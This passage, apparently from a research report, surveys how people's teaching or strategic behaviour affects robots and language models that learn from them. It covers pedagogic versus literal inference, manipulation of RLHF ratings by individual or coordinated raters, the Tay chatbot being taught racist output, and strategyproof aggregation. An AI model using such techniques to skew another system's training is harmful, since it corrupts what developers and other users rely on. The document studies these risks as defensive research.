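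In the paper's example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items first, then the robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considers only the value of her own items, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that she prefers staples, perhaps strongly, and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth 1, but the robot concludes that she values the two kinds equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

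A person who ignores the robot makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. A person who takes the robot into account compares 51, the total from making one of each, with 92(1 − θ), the total from staples alone. She makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). So even when the robot expects an efficient demonstration, giving one is not her best response. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to violate the assumption built into IRL.

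People behave differently when they teach. In *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2016), 60 people crossed grids of coloured tiles to reach a goal worth 10 points. Each of three colours was either safe or lost the participant 2 points per step, so there were eight possible reward functions. All the participants knew which colours were safe. Half earned points only for their own route. The others also earned the points another person scored on a different grid after watching them.

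The teachers visited a greater variety of safe colours and often went back and forth over them. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the people who were just doing the task. Steps on safe tiles carried no penalty, and the two groups earned about the same from their own routes. A standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that nobody is teaching, also recovered the true reward function better from the teachers' routes.

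### Grass or pavement

A literal person simply pursues the goal, while a pedagogic person acts so as to reveal it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, use the same two words for robots. A literal robot assumes that the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that she is pedagogic. (Other researchers call the second kind of robot "pragmatic".)

In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a destination and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. It already knows that the pavement is allowed. If the grass is off limits, everyone takes the pavement. If the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, but a pedagogic person always takes the grass, because taking the pavement wouldn't show the robot that the grass is allowed.

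Suppose the two possibilities start out equally likely and the person takes the pavement. By Bayes' rule, the literal robot calculates

P(grass is fine | pavement) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3

The pedagogic robot assumes that if grass were fine, the probability that she would take the pavement would be 0 rather than 1/2. The probability that grass is fine is then 0, so the robot is certain that grass is off limits.

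If she was teaching, the pedagogic robot is right and the literal robot is merely less sure than it could be. If she wasn't, and grass is fine, there is a 50% chance that she takes the pavement and leaves the pedagogic robot certain that grass isn't fine. A delivery robot with this false belief might roll into the road to get round a parked van when it could have crossed a corner of the lawn. It would have no reason to ask her first, since it has no doubt left to resolve. Further evidence doesn't help either, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of 0. The literal robot, by contrast, would raise its probability that grass is fine from 1/3 to 1 if it saw her cross the grass the next day.

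The table gives the average squared error of each robot's estimate, counting "fine" as 1 and "off limits" as 0.

| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedagogic person** | 0.056 | 0 |
| **Literal person** | 0.167 | 0.25 |

### A ranking of the four pairs

Milli and Dragan prove that the order in this table holds in every game where human and robot share a payoff. Let H0 be the literal human and R0 the robot that best-responds to her. H1 is the pedagogic human, who does at least as well with R0 as H0 does, and R1 is the robot that best-responds to H1. The construction resembles the level-k model, except that the human only has to improve at each level. If U is the shared payoff, then

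U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1)

The proof takes one step for each inequality:

1. R1 is the best response to H1, so no other robot does better with her, including R0.
2. H1 does at least as well with R0 as H0 does, by definition.
3. R0 is the best response to H0, so R1 can't do better with her.

The two middle terms cover the two ways the robot can be wrong about the human. A robot that treats a pedagogic human as literal, U(H1, R0), never does worse than one that treats a literal human as pedagogic, U(H0, R1).

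A designer chooses the robot but not the human, so she has to compare the robots across both kinds of people. The ranking guarantees that the literal robot has the better worst case, since its lowest payoff is U(H0, R0) and the pedagogic robot's is U(H0, R1), but it does not show that the literal robot is better on average. In the grass example, choosing the pedagogic robot adds 0.083 to the error when the person is literal and removes 0.056 when the person is pedagogic, so it lowers the average error only if more than 60% of people teach. A robot could also allow for both kinds of people. If it assumed that 70% of them teach, it would put the chance that grass is fine at 13% after seeing someone take the pavement, which is low enough to keep it off the lawn in most cases but still lets it learn that grass is fine.

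The proof relies on four assumptions. The payoff must be shared, which rules out teachers whose interests differ from the system's purpose. The robot must compute a true best response, which is rarely possible outside small examples. The human's attempt to teach must not make things worse, but it might. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) warns that people may teach a learning robot in counterproductive ways when their picture of it doesn't match its actual state. Finally, the two levels must be adjacent. The proof also works one level further up, for H1 and H2, but it does not cover a person who teaches as if the robot were pedagogic when the robot is literal.

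### The test on real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on Ho and colleagues' tile-grid data. They modeled a pedagogic person as someone who values points on the grid plus a bonus for each increase in the literal robot's belief in the true reward function. Both robots watched the recorded routes, updated their beliefs over the eight possible reward functions, and guessed the most probable one.

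With simulated people who followed the model exactly, the pedagogic robot learned more from teachers than the literal robot did, as the theory requires. With real people, the order of the top two pairs was reversed:

1. literal robot, person teaching
2. pedagogic robot, person teaching
3. literal robot, person just doing the task
4. pedagogic robot, person just doing the task

The difference between the first two was not statistically significant, so the data do not show that a literal robot is better with teachers. But they give no reason to prefer the pedagogic robot, even with people who were told to teach and paid for it. The pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were.

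One possible explanation is that some of the teachers didn't really teach. When Milli and Dragan checked which model fitted each person better, 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task fitted the literal model, but only 70.0% of the teachers fitted the pedagogic one. When they simulated a population in which only 70% of people taught, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed.

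They also tried a model in which each person switches between teaching and not teaching from one move to the next. An even mixture of the two fitted the group best. If everyone followed that mixture, the pedagogic robot would still be right 97% of the time. But individuals varied a good deal, and when the simulation used each person's own mixture, the robot's accuracy again fell to 90%.

This mixture accounts for only about ten percentage points. At 90% accuracy the pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal one, but with real teachers it did not. So people must have departed from the model in other ways, which Milli and Dragan could not identify. Adding 1% of either model to the other made it fit the teachers' behaviour far better, which suggests that each model gives almost no probability to some of the moves people made. This may help explain the result because, as in the grass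 example, a robot draws an extreme conclusion when it sees an action that is nearly impossible under its model.

The test was limited in two ways. The teachers thought they were demonstrating for another person, who might pick up hints that an algorithm would miss, so they might have taught a robot differently. The grids were also small. In a task with thousands of possible goals, a robot may need all of a teacher's hints to identify the right one.

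### Why better predictions can give worse inferences

When Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of people, the mixture model, it predicted the teachers' moves much better, but its guesses about the reward function did not improve.

They show with a small counterexample that a better predictor can even do worse. The version here keeps their numbers but uses an invented kitchen setting. Nine people each fetch one ingredient, and a robot has to guess whether each person wants soup or salad.

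| | Fetch bread | Fetch tomatoes | Fetch spinach |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Want soup** | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Want salad** | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Model A matches these frequencies exactly. Model B matches them for soup but reverses the salad probabilities, giving tomatoes 2/3 and spinach 1/3. Model A therefore predicts the nine choices better, giving them four times the probability that model B does.

Now let each model infer the meal from the ingredient, starting from even odds. Bread always means soup and spinach always means salad, so the models differ only on tomatoes. Model A gives soup and salad a chance of 1/2 each. Model B gives salad 2/3. Of the three people who fetched tomatoes, one wanted soup and two wanted salad. Model A gives the correct answers a joint probability of (1/2)³ = 0.125, and model B gives them 1/3 × (2/3)² = 0.148. So the worse predictor is better at inferring what people want.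 (The paper prints the last exponent as 3, but its own data give 2, and the result holds only with 2.)

Model B does better because two errors cancel out. The robot started from even odds although twice as many people wanted salad, and model B's mistake pushes its estimate back towards salad. With the right starting odds, model A would score 0.148 and model B 0.128. A robot that is right about both how people behave and how common each goal is will infer best on average, but if it is wrong about one, correcting the other can make its inferences worse.

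A model can also get better at predicting actions without becoming more useful for inferring goals. Most steps across a grid are the same whatever the reward function is. Predicting those steps more accurately raises a model's score, but the improvement cancels out in Bayes' rule because it applies equally to every possible goal.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) report a similar result from a much larger assistance game. The assistant had to help someone build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10^400 structures. The team compared eight models of the human builder, trained an assistant with each, and tested every assistant with all the other models. The table shows three of the eight. Lower prediction error is better, and the last row is for real people.

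| Model of the builder | Prediction error (working alone) | Share of house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues the goal almost perfectly | 12.23 | 99% |
| Imitates recorded people | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitates people and plans ahead | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | | 80% |

The pure imitator predicted people's next move best, but its small errors built up, and it finished far less of the house than people do. The models that also planned ahead predicted slightly worse but seemed to produce the best assistants, so a designer who chose by prediction error alone would have picked the wrong model.

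Laidlaw and colleagues then tested their preferred assistant with real people. It significantly reduced the number of blocks they had to place or break, and they rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. If someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the others. Its designers did not have to decide whether people are literal or pedagogic. Half of the recordings used to make the builder model showed people working with a human assistant, so the data already included any teaching they did. The data consisted of only 18 recordings of five people.

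### The case for pedagogic robots

Researchers who favour robots that expect people to teach them can point to large gains in simulation. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) simulated a person and a robot cooking one of four recipes, where only the person knew which. With a person who made some random errors, the pair cooked the right meal 97% of the time when the person taught and the robot expected it, compared with 46% when the person did not teach and the robot did not expect it. With a very erratic person, the rates fell to 29% and 24%.

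This comparison changes the person and the robot together, so it can't show which change improved the result. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) varied them separately in a similar cooking simulation. The table shows how often the person and robot made the right recipe. Each robot expects the person to choose either perfectly or with random errors.

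| Person's behaviour | Pedagogic robot, expects no errors | Pedagogic robot, expects errors | Literal robot, expects no errors | Literal robot, expects errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches, no errors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Teaches, some errors | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Doesn't teach, no errors | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Doesn't teach, some errors | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

The results depended far more on whether the person was teaching than on the robot's model of the person. With teachers, a literal robot whose model allowed for no errors did as well as the pedagogic robots. Differences of a few points mean little. In theory, the robot with an exactly correct model of the person should do at least as well as any other, but it comes second in the third row.

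Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with both kinds of virtual robot. The pedagogic robot was only marginally better overall (p = 0.08), but it was significantly better in the hardest version, which had five possible recipes. Ten of the 12 people preferred the pedagogic robot. This is the best evidence that real people can benefit from a pedagogic robot, though most participants had a technical background and all of them knew which robot was designed to interpret their actions as teaching. Many said they behaved in much the same way with both robots.

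A pedagogic robot can rely on very slight signals. In one of Malik and colleagues' solutions, a person who wants soup starts with tomatoes, and a person who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn, because any ingredient she picked might confuse the robot. If she paused to answer the phone, a robot that expected this signal would conclude that she wanted a sandwich. Fisac and colleagues mention the related problem that several codes may work equally well. Pressing a blue button could mean "bring the blue object" or "bring the red one", as long as the person and the robot agree. They expect people to settle on the obvious pairing, but many tasks have no obvious pairing.

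Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply to the concern about robots that misread people. They argue that a pedagogic robot responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control, even if its model of them is inaccurate. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and each will add one more. A squat shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top.

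Suppose the robot starts with a 20% belief that the person wants the squat shape, and she puts her block at the side. Someone who wanted the squat shape would certainly do that, while a literal person who wanted the tall shape would do it half the time. The literal robot's belief in the squat shape therefore rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

This is still below one half, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If she had put hers on top, the robot would have put its own at the side, which also makes the tall shape, so she can't get the squat one either way. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that this happens whenever the robot's starting belief in the squat shape is below 1/3, even if it assumes that she never makes a mistake.

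The pedagogic robot interprets a block at the side as a request for the squat shape and a block on top as a request for the tall one. Anyone who knows this code gets the shape she wants without extra effort, because either block can go first in the tall shape.

The example also shows how the code can hurt people who don't know it. If 20% of people want the squat shape and nobody is teaching, the literal robot is right 80% of the time but always wrong for people who want the squat shape. The pedagogic robot is right only 60% of the time, because half of the people who want the tall shape start at the side. It does better on average only if more than half of people use the code. People who work with the same robot every day might plausibly do so, but visitors are much less likely to. A robot that could ask people which shape they want would avoid the problem. The paper's results are purely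 theoretical and assume that choices become perfectly rational.

### When the model of the person is wrong in other ways

A literal robot is safer than a pedagogic one, but it may still be unsafe. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied the three most common models of human behaviour used in IRL, including Boltzmann rationality. All three assume that people pursue their goals more or less optimally. They found that very small differences between the assumed model and people's actual behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. Their measure of error ignores harmless differences between reward functions, so a large error means that the algorithm ranks some courses of action wrongly.

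More data of the same kind may not help. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that an algorithm cannot learn both a person's goals and how she pursues them from the same behaviour, even if it prefers the simplest joint explanation. Someone who always takes the pavement may dislike walking on grass, be teaching a robot to keep off it, or be following her usual route.

A designer who knows what kind of mistake people make can sometimes correct for it. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) considers people who compare two short clips of a robot's movements. One person knows that the robot can move through walls and another doesn't, so they may prefer different clips even though both want the robot to reach the same place. If the algorithm accounts for what each person expects to happen after the clip ends, it can recover the right reward function despite the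 second person's false belief.

Teachers also change as they teach. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning. It notes that earlier work allowed for uncertain or error-prone people but still assumed that their policy stays fixed. A person who teaches a robot is usually still learning too, since she finds out what it has misunderstood only after it gets something wrong.

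The alternative is to change what people do so that it fits the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tries this for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. Its experiments include training people and changing the question they answer. Milli and Dragan similarly propose making robots easier to teach, and think simpler robots may turn out to be better because people can predict what those robots will learn. Ho and colleagues' experiment suggests that changing people's behaviour need not be difficult, because brief instructions and a bonus were enough to make many of them teach. The bonus depended on how well the learner did, so the teachers had good reason to be honest.

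## Feedback from people with aims of their own

Unlike the teachers in Ho and colleagues' experiment, people who rate a chatbot's answers or click on songs may want something from the system that its developer and other users do not. If they know that it learns from them, they can try to steer it towards what they want. Experiments show that people change their behaviour when they know they are training an AI. Most of what is known about how much a determined rater could gain this way, and about the drawbacks of preventing it, comes from theory.

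### Training an AI to be fair

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often turn down small ones. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had 213 people respond to 24 proposals for splitting $10. About half knew that their answers would train an AI they would face in a later session, and saw a picture of a webcam as a reminder. This group rejected offers of $1 to $3 significantly more often than the others did (p = 0.01), but responded to offers of $4 to $6 as the others did. Whether a proposal came from an AI or a person made no significant difference.

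These people might have wanted better offers for themselves later. A second experiment therefore included people who knew that only others would face the AI, and they rejected more unfair offers too. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports the same pattern across five studies, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants. People who had trained the AI still behaved the same way when they came back, even after learning that their choices would no longer train anything.

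They gave up only a little money to do this. In the 2023 experiment, participants received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round. Rejecting $3 therefore had a 1 in 24 chance of costing them 15 cents, an average of about 0.6 cents.

It is also unclear whether the participants were trying to teach the AI anything. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool says that the team did not ask about motives and that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences". Mentioning the training may just have brought out their dislike of unfair offers, which would also help explain why the behaviour continued after the training ended. In that case the behaviour was not strategic, because participants were not choosing a best response to what the AI would do. The developer has the same problem either way, because the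 data include choices that people would not have made if no AI had been learning from them.

People are less generous when being fair means giving up an advantage. *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) used dictator games, in which one player alone decides how to split the money. Each dictator made 30 choices between two splits. An algorithm learned from those choices and then made one more on the dictator's behalf, also for real money. Some dictators knew that the algorithm would also decide for a future pair of players. Neither this knowledge nor a later payment that depended on the future pair's earnings changed their behaviour. Dictators chose fairer splits only when there was also a 50% chance that they would receive the payment meant for the other player.

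The two results may differ because of who was treated unfairly. The people in the ultimatum game received the bad offers themselves, and rejecting one also punished whoever had made it. The dictators had nobody to punish and would have had to give up their own advantage. A developer can't assume that people who know they are training an AI will set it a good example.

### What a rater gains by exaggerating

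Developers of language models commonly show raters two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They use the choices to train a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The usual model of the raters' choices, called Bradley–Terry, is Boltzmann rationality with two options. It allows for mistakes but treats every choice as evidence of what the rater likes. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) point out that existing methods typically assume honest feedback.

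Suppose ten raters compare A and B many times, and nine of them pick each option half the time. The tenth values A one unit more than B. If she answers sincerely, and so picks A 73% of the time, A wins 52% of comparisons. If she picks A every time, A wins 55%, and she looks like someone with a very strong preference.

She can also gain by lying about answers she cares less about. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 review, notes that pooled preference training can act like a Borda count, a voting rule in which an option earns a point each time a voter ranks it above another. Suppose three raters rank the answers A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. Then A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so the model learns to give answer B. If two of A's supporters falsely rank B last, B falls to 5 points and A wins.

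### The mean and the median

In an invented example, a developer asks five raters how cautious a chatbot should be about medical questions, on a scale from 0 to 10. They want 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and each prefers a result closer to their own number. If the developer uses the mean, honest reports give 5. If the last rater reports 10 instead of 8, the mean rises to 5.4.

The best report for the rater who wants 6 now depends on what she thinks the others will do. If the last rater is honest, she should report 10, which brings the mean to 5.8. If the last rater exaggerates, she should report 9, which makes the mean exactly 6. The result therefore depends on how many steps ahead the raters reason.

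If each of the five gives the report that serves them best given what the others report, the reports end up at 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10. The mean is 5 again, because the exaggerations cancel out. But the developer sees a population split between two extremes, and might build two versions of the chatbot for people who mostly wanted something in the middle.

The median, or middle report, avoids this problem. It is 5 when everyone is honest and stays at 5 when the last rater reports 10. She could move it only by reporting less than 5, which would move it away from what she wants. The same reasoning applies to the other raters, so honesty is a best response whatever anyone else reports. Economists call a rule with this property strategyproof. A developer who uses such a rule doesn't need to know how deeply the raters reason.

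Some raters may still misreport. When Georganas and colleagues had people play a game in which one guess was best whatever the opponent did, hardly anyone chose it. A developer would probably have to convince raters that exaggerating cannot help them.

The median also ignores how far the other raters are from the middle. If five raters want 2, 2, 2, 9 and 10, the mean is 5 but the median is 2, and it would still be 2 if the two who want a cautious chatbot had not answered.

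### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that strategyproof rules, under which nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences, are rare. If a rule can choose among at least three outcomes and people may rank them in any order, it can be strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, which always picks the favourite of one fixed person. With only two possible outcomes, majority voting is strategyproof. Gibbard later extended the result to rules that use chance, which allow a fairer version of dictatorship in which the developer draws a rater at random and picks her favourite.

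The theorem does not apply to the median here because the example does not allow every ranking. Each rater has one favourite number and likes the others less the further they are from it. Such preferences are called single-peaked. Suppose instead that the rater who wants 8 thinks a chatbot should either be very careful about medicine or speak freely, and hates a compromise, so she prefers 4 to 5. She can then gain by falsely reporting 0, which moves the median from 5 to 4.

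Preferences about a chatbot's answers are often like this. Someone may prefer either a full explanation or a one-line refusal to a vague paragraph in between. Answers also differ in many ways at once, so there may be no single scale on which to find a middle.

### The harm one rater can do

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the theorem to learning from human feedback. They start with a method that estimates what each rater wants and then maximises the total across raters. Their smallest example has two raters and two answers, with labels invented for this report. One rater cares only about accuracy and the other only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on warmth.

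| | Value of A to the accuracy rater | Value of A to the warmth rater | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both honest** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| **Accuracy rater claims to dislike warmth** | 0 (claimed) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The lie makes the system choose B. The accuracy rater gains 0.25 and the warmth rater loses 0.5.

They also prove that, in the worst case, one strategic rater can destroy almost all the value of the result. Suppose 100 people each value answer A at 0.01, and one more person gets almost nothing from either answer but very slightly prefers B. Answer B rhymes, which nobody cares about. If she claims to value rhymes at a little over 1, the system chooses B, and the other 100 people lose all the value they would have gotten from A.

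This worst case occurs only if the 100 have weak preferences and the rule lets one person claim a preference as strong as all of theirs combined. Giving every rater the same total weight would stop the rhyming attack, but the accuracy rater's lie would still work. The result shows a risk in adding up reported strengths of preference, but it doesn't establish what one disgruntled contractor could do to a commercial chatbot.

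A method that fully prevents manipulation can serve raters poorly as a group. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* raters, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/*k* of the best possible total value to the raters. For example, ten raters might each value a different answer at 1, a shared second choice at 0.99, and everything else at 0. The shared choice is worth 9.9 in total, while one rater's favourite is worth only 1, whether that rater is fixed in advance or drawn at random.

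Their own method achieves better results by allowing raters a small incentive to lie. It estimates how much each rater values each feature of an answer, takes the median for each feature, and allows for errors in the estimates. Because of those errors, it is only approximately strategyproof. The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks as she supplies more comparisons, roughly halving when the number of comparisons quadruples. With enough raters and comparisons, the method approaches the best possible total.

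This works only if the developer can adjust each feature independently. That is a strong assumption for a chatbot, because making a medical answer more cautious usually makes it less informative.

Real disagreements may also be milder than the worst cases. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, tested a version of the random-rater rule on people's recorded choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The rule lost only a limited share of the best possible total. In theory, it does badly when a small group cares a great deal and a large majority slightly prefers the opposite, but they did not find this pattern in the four data sets. For the chatbot answers, however, some of the 2,387 raters were worse off than if the model had chosen at random.

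Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that ordinary pooled training becomes strategyproof if raters always pick the answer they prefer. A rater who already picks A every time cannot exaggerate that preference. In their model, the finished AI still chooses between answers with some randomness, roughly as a randomly drawn rater would. But in the Borda example, error-free raters gained by lying because the developer trained the AI to give the top-scoring answer every time, which gave supporters of the runner-up a reason to mark down the leader.

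### Making it costly to mislead

In an assistance game with one person, the person and the robot want the same thing. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that tries to maximise the total payoff of several people, each of whom cares only about her own. In a simulation on a small grid, the robot learned from two people's routes. The second person did best with an honest route when their tastes overlapped, but did better with a misleading one when the first person wanted something the second did not value at all.

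In a follow-up with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that a computer can quickly work out the best misleading route, so the difficulty of the calculation offers no protection. To mislead, the person acts as if she likes or dislikes something more than she does. Fickinger and colleagues propose learning from actions that matter to the person in themselves, so that she loses something by lying.

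Their example is a vote among three people on three options, with ties broken at random. Suppose the options are worth 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to one voter, and the other two vote for her second and third choices. If she votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her on average. If she votes for her second choice, it wins and she gets 0.4. Suppose each voter also receives what the option she votes for is worth to her. Lying still gains her 0.07 on the result, but she loses 0.1 on the vote, so she is better off being honest. With this change, the share of all possible preferences that can give a voter a reason to lie falls from a third to a ninth.

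A programmer who accepts a suggested fix has to use it, so her choice is harder to fake than that of someone paid a few cents to compare two answers he doesn't have to use. Where feedback has no such consequences, developers could use money to create them. One option is the VCG mechanism, which charges each participant for the loss that her report causes the others. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) applies it to preference feedback. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) seeks a way of weighting workers' feedback so that truthful workers gain more influence or pay over time. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical, and a company seems unlikely to charge its users for clicking a thumbs-down button.

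### Clicking to shape later recommendations

People who use recommender systems have a clearer reason to act strategically than most paid raters, because their behaviour affects the recommendations they get. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it in two five-minute sessions. The songs were random, regardless of what people did. Before the second session, some people were told that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened.

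The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average and the second group 6.4. A wish to please the experimenters could explain why the first group clicked more, but it explains the second group's behavior less well. Their instructions did not mention likes, yet they clicked less than people with no information about the algorithm.

Cen and colleagues also told half of the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end. These people liked or disliked 3.6 more songs and skipped three more within the first five seconds. They did not respond more strongly than the others to the description of the algorithm, although they should have if people were carefully planning ahead. This may be because many of them already believed from experience that likes matter most.

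In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described adjusting their behaviour on real platforms to influence what they would see later, and 28% did not. These figures are rough, because ChatGPT sorted the answers and its results varied considerably between runs. Some people ignored songs they enjoyed so that the platform would not flood them with similar ones. One wanted more punk music, so they gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated. Another liked and disliked things more or less at random to stop YouTube from pigeonholing them.

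The Blink-182 listener was trying to help by teaching the algorithm, much as a pedagogic person teaches a robot, but an algorithm that takes each like literally would conclude that she enjoyed the song. Cen and colleagues warn that a platform could misread such data when it tests a new algorithm, because more likes might mean that people prefer the new recommendations or that they are working harder to correct them.

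Some users also try to change what other people see. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) reports a survey of 100 users of recommender systems, 32 of whom had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, for this purpose. Several wanted to help small creators, and others hoped to slow the spread of misinformation.

This kind of insincere clicking can improve a system. A recommender that has learned little about a minority's tastes may show that minority whatever the majority likes. Fedorova and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, majority users can correct this by boosting something the minority would enjoy. The boost must be large enough to affect the recommender, but not so large that it classifies the boosters as members of the minority. In a simulation with data from the book site Goodreads, 80% of mainstream readers added niche books to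 their shelves. Recommendations for readers of those books improved considerably, and the model's overall accuracy hardly changed. Few real campaigns could recruit 80% of the mainstream, and the same method would work for a group promoting something harmful.

### How much manipulation to expect

Most raters have little incentive or ability to manipulate a language model. A contractor comparing answers about recipes and spreadsheets may not care which answer wins, and probably doesn't know how the developer combines the ratings. In a pool of 1,000 raters, one who reports 10 instead of 8 moves the mean by 0.002.

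Careless ratings may well be a bigger problem than strategic ones. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that raters often have no real opinion and make one up on the spot. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. None of the experiments on strategic behaviour described here measured an effect of that kind on a real language model.

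But people sometimes try to influence a result even when each has only a tiny effect on it. Treiman and colleagues' participants gave up money, if only a fraction of a cent, to train an AI they would never encounter. People can also act together. If 100 of the 1,000 raters report two points too high, the mean moves by 0.2. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist messages without needing a theory of how it combined its inputs, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

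Even a large pool of raters can include very few who rate a particular topic. If a thousand people rate a chatbot's answers, perhaps only five rate those about a particular border dispute, and if raters can choose their topics, those five may be the ones who care most about it. Developers also have less control over feedback from the public than over feedback from contractors. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that contracts, performance tests and questions with known answers are not feasible for ordinary anonymous users. Manipulation is therefore a smaller worry when contractors rate answers to everyday questions than when anyone can use a feedback button to rate answers on a contested subject.

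Measures against careless raters can give strategic ones more influence. Someone pushing an agenda is likely to answer very consistently. Suppose 10 out of 100 raters are manipulators, and the developer removes 30 honest but inconsistent people. The manipulators' share of the pool then rises from 10% to 14%, and the remaining data look cleaner.

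## Choosing how much strategic reasoning to assume

Assuming too much strategic reasoning can do as much harm as assuming too little. A developer who treated every rater as a manipulator, for example, would lose the information that honest raters provide. How much to assume depends on how harmful each mistake would be, although a designer can sometimes find a rule that works about equally well however strategically people behave.

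### Missing in both directions

Suppose the crowd in a beauty contest guesses 33.3 on average, as a group of level-1 players would. The winning number is then two-thirds of that, or 22.2. A player who expects the others to guess at random chooses 33.3 and misses by 11.1. A player who overestimates the crowd by one step chooses 14.8 and misses by 7.4. A player who expects the others to think three steps ahead chooses 9.9 and misses by 12.3. In this example, assuming slightly too much strategic reasoning works better than assuming slightly too little, but assuming far too much works worse than either.

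In the contest, a miss of ten points is equally bad in either direction. Outside the laboratory, assuming too much strategic reasoning and assuming too little rarely do equal harm. A robot that wrongly assumes people are trying to teach it can become certain of something false, and a scholarship office that expects everyone to game its threshold turns away honest applicants who qualify. The designers of the always-cautious car on the one-lane bridge expected too little strategy from other drivers, and the car only lost its turn. But a pharmacy that makes the same mistake about its patients may supply a drug dealer for months.

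### A guard with two sites

In an invented example, a guard can cover one of two sites each night. Site A holds goods worth 3 and site B holds goods worth 1. An attacker picks one site and takes all the goods there if it is unguarded, but gets nothing if the guard is there.

If attackers choose at random, the guard should always cover A. She then loses 1 on half the nights, or 0.5 on average. Once attackers have learned her rule, they all go to B, and she loses 1 every night. She could anticipate this and cover B instead, and she would lose nothing while they keep going there. But if they return to A, or never learned the rule and still choose at random, she loses 3 each night they attack A. Thinking further ahead doesn't help, because each side's best response keeps switching between A and B.

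She can avoid this circular guessing by making her average loss the same whichever target the attacker chooses. If she covers A on a randomly chosen share *p* of nights, she loses an average of 3(1 − *p*) when he attacks A and *p* when he attacks B. These are equal at *p* = 0.75. She then loses an average of 0.75 a night whether he picks at random, has studied her for a year, or is trying to outguess her.

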